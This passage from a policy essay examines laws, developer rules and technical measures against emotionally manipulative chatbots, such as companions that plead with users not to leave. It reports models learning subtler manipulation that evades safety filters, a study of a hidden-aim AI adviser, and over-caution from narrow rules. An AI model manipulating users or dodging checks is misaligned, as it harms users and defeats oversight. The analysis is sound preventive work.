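New York chose to require age checks, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains. The checks also burden adults, who may have to prove their age before talking to a chatbot about their marriage or their drinking, and who might reasonably refuse to link such conversations to a passport. The January bill addressed this by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either didn't rely solely on government identification or kept the user anonymous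 to the company, and to delete the information after the check. That would help, but someone still has to carry out the check, and methods that guess age from a face or writing will sometimes be wrong.

Banning the plea for all users would avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't need to know who is 17.

### China's rules

China regulates emotional chatbots for adults as well as children. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. Article 2, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. This is narrower than the five broadest American definitions because it excludes a program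 that only answers tax questions.

China's measures address more than sexual content and suicide. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues, describes them as China's first rules in which the central danger is the influence a chatbot gains by seeming human.

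The draft published for comment in December 2025 barred services from harming users' dignity or mental health through emotional manipulation, and from setting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Companies could not make replacing users' social lives, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence a design goal. LexisNexis' *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction* reports that companies had to warn users against excessive use and intervene at signs of addiction. They also had to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services had to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The wording of the final measures may differ.

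The rule on leaving fits F better than anything in the two American states' laws. It covers the loneliness and the secret equally, because both make it harder for the user to leave, and a regulator can apply it without deciding whether the chatbot expressed an emotion. Since "obstruct" arguably suggests preventing someone from leaving more than making a sad remark, a regulator could specify that when a user says goodbye, the chatbot must accept it in its next message.

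Another objection to the Chinese approach is that its purposes go beyond protecting users. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) says the measures also aim to safeguard national security and public interests. A government can use such broad aims to control what chatbots tell people about politics. However, another country could adopt the rule on leaving without those aims.

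### Lonely users

Laws that restrict chatbots from simulating feeling may take comfort away from people who have little of it. 董 and 汪 (2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*) accept that human-like AI services meet a real need for emotional company but also create dependence. They criticise China's measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard, and suggest taking users' mental condition into account.

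The evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness is mixed. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that talking with a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a time. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier at the end, though lonelier people may have used it more.

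The objection has some force against S9051B, which bars chatbots from acting as a minor's friend. Losing such a friend is a real loss for a bullied sixteen-year-old who talks to nobody else, even if the legislature is right that most children are better off without one. The objection is much weaker against a ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay. A chatbot can ask about a user's day, remember her sister's name and wish her good night without making her feel responsible for its happiness. Such pleas can also harm lonely users the most, because they have fewer people to log off for.

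### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Union is approaching the same problem through consumer law. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It keeps the directive's blacklist, including the bans on false deadlines and on telling customers that the seller's livelihood is at stake.

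Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms. It would therefore cover the private clinic's booking page and a companion app on which users publish nothing. As with Article 25, a private chat may not count as part of the "interface".

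*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says the proposal would also write into law the Commission's view that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". This would strengthen a case against F.

A new section of the blacklist would ban ten digital practices in all circumstances. These include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), as well as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The blacklist would therefore cover false urgency about stock as well as time.

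Neither writer gives confirmshaming or emotional pressure as an example. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had asked in its position paper for the blacklist to include "emotionally manipulative framing" that pressures people or distorts their decisions (EDRi, 2026). Without a specific ban, a regulator could still use Article 10 against a button reading "No, my health doesn't matter to me", but would have to show that the button was likely to manipulate people. The Commission could later add such buttons to the blacklist without a new law.

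The case for a longer blacklist is that dark patterns have spread even though existing law often forbids them, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (BEUC, 2026) cites a 2022 Commission study which found that 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps used at least one dark pattern.

In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities would continue to handle smaller cases, so the clinic would be less likely to face a Commission fine than the maker of a global companion app. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed on any of this, and the rules would apply only a year after the law came into force.

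### Addictive design and the off switch

An addictive design prolongs use beyond what the user intends. The Spanish regulators AEPD and CNMC, in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, see the problem as beginning when engagement becomes the objective. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that the term "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of two EU proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission put forward in September 2026.

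Regulators can already take some action against addictive design. In early 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It also opened a case against the shopping platform Shein over points and similar rewards for activity (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*). *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* argues that consumer law, properly interpreted, already prohibits the most engaging designs, for example as undue influence.

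Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions as examples. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that a leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong an interaction, which fairly describes F.

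Turning off autoplay is simple, but it is less clear what a companion chatbot's switch would turn off. If it removed the simulated relationship, nothing would be left of the product, and few users would touch it. If it removed only the tricks that prolong conversations, the user would keep her companion and lose the pleas. The second version is more useful, though it gives the company an awkward setting to name. ("Let Mia beg me to stay" would at least be honest.)

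Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them engaged. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the off switch to lead to inconvenient menus, irritated users and eventually a campaign to weaken the law, as happened with cookie banners.

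The Commission has a point about user experience. Many people like it when the next episode starts by itself, and the 58 per cent came from people who already wanted regulation. But a setting is a poor remedy for F, because the users most attached to a chatbot are the least likely to look for a setting that makes it act less attached, and those who would miss its pleas don't benefit from them. A switch may be enough for features that many users enjoy, but a chatbot's pleas when a user tries to leave should be off by default or banned by law.

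A company accused of manipulating a user could also defend itself by pointing out that she never changed the switch's setting. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to make clear that offering the switch doesn't excuse a practice that Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices already forbids.

Some critics reject the whole category of "addictive design". The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls the term misleading because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It also asks whether books and television would count as addictive under a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use. This is a good objection to the name, because nobody can say how many hours of video are excessive for everyone, and thriller writers also end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading.

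A law can protect people's time without relying on a medical diagnosis, just as the ban on false deadlines doesn't depend on a diagnosis of compulsive shopping. It could apply to features that work against an intention the user has expressed. That intention is easy to establish when a user has just told a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, but hard to establish for endless scrolling, because people rarely announce when they mean to stop.

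Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the Commission's planned KIDS Act would bar children under 13 from social media and require companies to make their platforms safe for older minors. The Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. The two proposals therefore share New York's problem, because adults will have to prove their age more often as the protections for children diverge from those for adults.

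## Design rules for models, feeds and notifications

A law can forbid chatbots from pleading with users who try to leave, but developers still have to build chatbots that comply. They can train a model on written rules, change what a system rewards, or limit when and how its messages reach people. They can also build software that detects manipulative text and warns the reader, although no reliable version seems to exist yet.

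### What a model may write

The large AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) sets several red lines, including a ban on using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged.

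One of the five values that organize the new edition is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that agency. This counts against text C even if its false figure saves lives, because a model that frightens a patient for her own good is making her decision for her.

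The rule closest to text F dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI made it a root-level rule, so neither users nor companies that build apps on the model can override it. On paper, this means a companion app can't instruct an OpenAI model to plead.

Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favours cultivating good judgement in the company's model, Claude, though it grants that clear rules make violations easier to spot. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "non-manipulative" among the kinds of honesty the constitution requires. Claude may appeal to people's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. This standard for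 appeals is close to the test of a fitting emotion. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if the person would be upset to learn how Claude was influencing them. It also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, even if the company that runs the app asks it to.

Both documents would allow B and rule out F. They give less guidance on a clinic that asks for D. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude tells people, while its rules on avoiding harm apply to what Claude writes for somebody else to send. Whether Claude should write D therefore depends on how much harm one shaming text does, which may not be much.

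Google's main rule on manipulation requires extra safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The rule, added to the company's Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, applies if someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind that finding. Such a high threshold makes sense for a rule that could delay a release, but like the harm threshold in the EU's AI Act, it doesn't catch small emotional pleas, even when there are a million of them. OpenAI did the opposite in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework and left the matter largely to the Model Spec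 and its usage policies.

Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against published rules, using software to write the test questions and developers' own models to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent on average against Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent against OpenAI's rules, with a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and a model may grade its own developer's products leniently, so current compliance rates could be higher or lower.

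OpenAI reports better figures in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where it says that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the replies that fell short of standards it had set itself by 65 to 80 per cent. If 10 replies in 100 had fallen short before, between 2 and 3.5 still would.

Some model habits become apparent only after release. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which work much like F's "I was about to tell you something". In October, it made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

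The biggest gap in a developer's rules is that they cover only its own models. A company that wants its chatbot to plead with users can download a model with public weights and train it to do so.

### What a system rewards

Written rules can conflict with what a system is optimised for. If a health app keeps the notifications that people open most, this creates daily pressure to break a rule against exaggeration. Changing the measure of success removes some of that pressure.

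Suppose that, in the app whose users open 5 per cent of its plain notifications and 6 per cent of its frightening ones, 1 user in 1,000 switches notifications off after a plain one and 5 in 1,000 do so after a frightening one. If the app subtracts five openings for each switch-off, 1,000 plain notifications score 50 − 5 = 45 and 1,000 frightening ones score 60 − 25 = 35. The plain ones now score higher, and would do so at any penalty above two and a half openings.

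A penalty for losing users discourages only the tactics that people resent. It would not discourage a companion chatbot from hinting that it has left something unsaid, because such hints didn't measurably increase people's desire to quit.

A feed can also rank posts by what people say they want to see. In Milli and colleagues' study, this reduced anger but not attacks on the other political side. The method requires people to answer questions, and most won't answer many, so a platform would have to predict most of the answers from a small sample.

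Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90 per cent of left-wing readers and 10 per cent of right-wing readers like a furious post about a hospital closure, while 40 per cent of each group like a calmer one. The furious post has the higher average approval, at 50 per cent to 40. If the platform multiplies the two groups' approval rates instead, the calmer post ranks higher, at 0.16 to 0.09.

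X uses a more elaborate version to choose which Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, to show under a post. Its software fits this equation to the ratings that volunteers give:

rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term explains most of its approval and its score for helpfulness stays low. X shows a note once that score reaches about 0.40. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that posts got about 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared than they otherwise would have. But many notes appear only after a post has done most of its spreading, and the result concerns corrections, not emotional tone. Bridging also does nothing about a fear that both sides share, such as the fear of cancer, so C could do very well under it.

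The clearest evidence that reranking a feed can change feelings is an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

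That is a small change, though the researchers compare it to about three years of the usual drift between the parties. It is probably larger than the effect of Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts during a heated campaign and measured the effect within days, while Stray and colleagues followed people for up to six months. Nobody yet knows whether the larger effect would last.

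### When and how a message arrives

Some rules restrict delivery without changing the ranking. The simplest is that when a user says she is leaving, the chatbot's next message must accept this and give her no reason to stay. A company can test this before each release by saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit. The wellbeing app Flourish passed that audit, so it is evidently possible to build a chatbot that doesn't plead with users to stay.

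The rule needs one exception. When a user writes "goodbye, and thank you for everything" after an hour of talking about suicide, she is not just signing off for the night, and the chatbot should direct her to help. A companion rule should cover notifications, because otherwise the app could wish a user good night and then send "I can't stop thinking about what you said" ten minutes later.

A cap on notifications would limit how often a sender can make emotional appeals. In 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues reported a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users. Those who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. Those who received none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out, which suggests a cap rather than a ban. However, a cap would not restrict wording,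 and it might encourage senders to make each message more alarming.

Pauses can help when users themselves spread the message. In 2020, Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company said people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt. In a later experiment on Twitter, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues showed people a prompt when they were about to post something that software had flagged as offensive. Most people clicked past the prompt, but the group that saw it posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than the group that didn't. A pause also slows true warnings, so official alerts about fires and floods should be exempt.

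A workable rule for urgency is that no message may mention a deadline unless the system can look it up. The clinic's software would give the model a date and a statement of what changes then, both taken from the booking system. If those fields are empty, the model may not write "by Friday" or "last chance". This would keep the model from inventing a deadline. The clinic could still enter a false date, but the record would make the lie easier to prove. The rule also doesn't settle whether it is fair for the clinic to make up a deadline and then enforce it.

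### Detection and warnings

Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, whose list of manipulative cues Akbulut and colleagues used, also suggested ways to reduce manipulation by AI systems. Developers can instruct a model not to manipulate, train it further on people's ratings, or have testers try to provoke manipulation before release. They can also look inside the model for signs of manipulation, or run a classifier that labels each reply as manipulative or not.

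The designer of a classifier first has to choose a definition of manipulation. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which light some things and leave others dark. A classifier built to find hidden influence would pass D, since nothing in D is hidden. One built to find every kind of pressure might flag a running partner's friendly nagging.

When manipulation is rare, even an accurate classifier will often be wrong when it flags a reply. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of replies that contain a cue (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those that don't (its specificity). When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a goal but didn't ask it to manipulate, 8.8 per cent of its replies contained a cue. In 1,000 such replies, the classifier would correctly flag about 79 of the 88 with a cue and wrongly flag about 91 of the other 912, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

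The table repeats the sum for the other rates that the study found.

| What the model was doing | Replies with a cue, per 1,000 | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating on instruction | 303 | 273 | 70 | 80% |
| Pursuing a goal | 88 | 79 | 91 | 46% |
| Helping the user decide (simulated) | 19 | 17 | 98 | 15% |

The classifier is therefore least reliable on the most honest systems. If its specificity rose to 99 per cent, it would wrongly flag only 9 replies in the second row, and 90 per cent of its flags would be correct.

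Another remedy is to wait for several flags. If the errors are independent, a clean conversation of five replies has a 41 per cent chance of at least one false flag, but less than a 1 per cent chance of three. This would work for a chatbot that presses its user throughout a conversation, but it would miss F, which comes only once, at the end.

Warnings can protect people if they are accurate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask an AI system for advice on a subject such as managing money. The system had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards risky investments. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the system could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small tag under each manipulative reply, which labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could click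 to highlight the manipulative phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and its likely motive.

People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief that the system was promoting, 78 per cent less than the 15.3 points for people who didn't see them. They also trusted the system's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the group without warnings. But they rarely challenged its motives, and they offered no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages. The warnings seem to have worked mostly by changing how people read the advice.

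The system had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice as a tag, so the tags did not come from a classifier. When Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that saw only the text, it agreed with human judges hardly better than chance, scoring at most 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges' agreement with each other was only 0.352 to 0.486. The classifier in the table is therefore much better than any they could build.

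The experiment also gave everyone the same manipulative adviser, so the result can't show what happens when a warning flags honest advice. A patient who sees "emotional pressure" under an accurate message about a lump may ignore advice that she needs. The study also didn't test the notice separately from the tags, so the notice alone might have caused most of the effect.

For now, classifiers seem better suited to audits than to warnings. Errors matter less when a developer compares thousands of replies from two versions of a model, if the classifier makes similar errors on both. Smith and colleagues also suggest using the system's plan to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it. This works only if the developer wants to stop such replies and the plan accurately describes what the model is doing.

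### Objections

Rules like these could make AI writing bland. A model that learns to avoid all emotion would never write B, and it would give a charity that asked for an appeal a dry list of facts. Training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help may come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This risk is a good reason to word the rule as Anthropic does, so that it permits accurate and relevant appeals, and to test models for excessive caution as well as for manipulation. It doesn't justify having no rule, because a text can be moving without a false deadline.

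A classifier can cause deaths if it blocks a fair warning as an exaggerated appeal to fear. If B saves two lives for every 10,000 people who receive it, blocking it means two more deaths per 10,000 people. A clinic that sends one text to 10,000 people can avoid this by having a nurse read whatever the classifier flags, which takes a minute. A nurse can't read 10,000 individually written texts, so for those the clinic could let the model vary the greeting and the appointment time while people approve the sentences about risk.

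These rules may cost companies less money than they fear. Meta's data scientists reported in 2022 that when Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications, their use of the app fell at first but recovered within a year and ended slightly higher. Meta had an interest in reporting good news, though, and the finding may not apply to chatbots that let users leave with a plain goodbye. A company that stops its chatbot from hinting, as users leave, that it has more to say gives up real use while its rivals keep theirs, so it has a reason to want a law that applies to all of them.

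The most serious objection to these rules is that a system optimized to hold attention will tend to exploit whatever they don't cover. If a classifier flags the word "lonely", for example, the system may learn to write "It's quiet here now" instead. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval, then tried adding safety examples to the training and having another model reject harmful replies. Both measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the checks missed.

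Developers should change the reward before adding a filter, because a chatbot that isn't rewarded for longer sessions is less likely to learn subtler wording that gets past the filter. They can also use one classifier in training and keep another for audits, so that the model isn't trained to pass the audit. Rules about conduct are harder to evade than rules about words. For example, "Give no reason to stay" covers messages that mention loneliness, secrets or a quiet room, although somebody still has to judge what counts as a reason.

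### Four texts rewritten

C, D, E and F can each follow these rules and still keep a legitimate purpose. The new versions follow the rules provided that everything in them is true, including the clinic's offers of help.

- (C) "This cancer kills about 10 in every 1,000 people your age within ten years. Screening cuts that to about 6. By the time it causes pain it has usually spread, so don't wait for symptoms. Of every 1,000 people tested, about 50 get a false alarm and 2 have an operation they didn't need. Reply to book, or to tell us you don't want it."
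- (D) "We wrote to you in March about a screening test and haven't heard back. If other people depend on you, that may be one more reason to have it. If it's hard to get away, reply HELP and we'll look for a time or place that suits you. If you've decided against it, reply NO and we'll stop reminding you."
- (E) "We are holding 10.20 on Tuesday for you until midnight on Friday. After that we'll offer it to someone else, but you can book another time all year round."
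- (F) "Good night, sleep well. We can carry on with the lighthouse story whenever you like."

The new version of C still gives its reader something to fear, but that fear is now based on the true figures, and she also learns how the test can harm her. This version may bring in fewer people than the lie did.

D keeps the one relevant reason in the original, that a parent's health matters to her children, and drops the accusation. The woman who can't leave her disabled husband alone now has a reply she can give. People who have thought about the test and don't want it can say so without insulting themselves.

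The deadline in E now comes from the booking system. If the clinic doesn't give the slot to someone else on Saturday, the new text is as false as the old one.

F lets the user leave and gives her a reason to return. It makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings and withholds nothing. It also depends on a fact the company can check. If she and the chatbot never began a lighthouse story, or the app has deleted it, the company has only replaced one invented reason with another.
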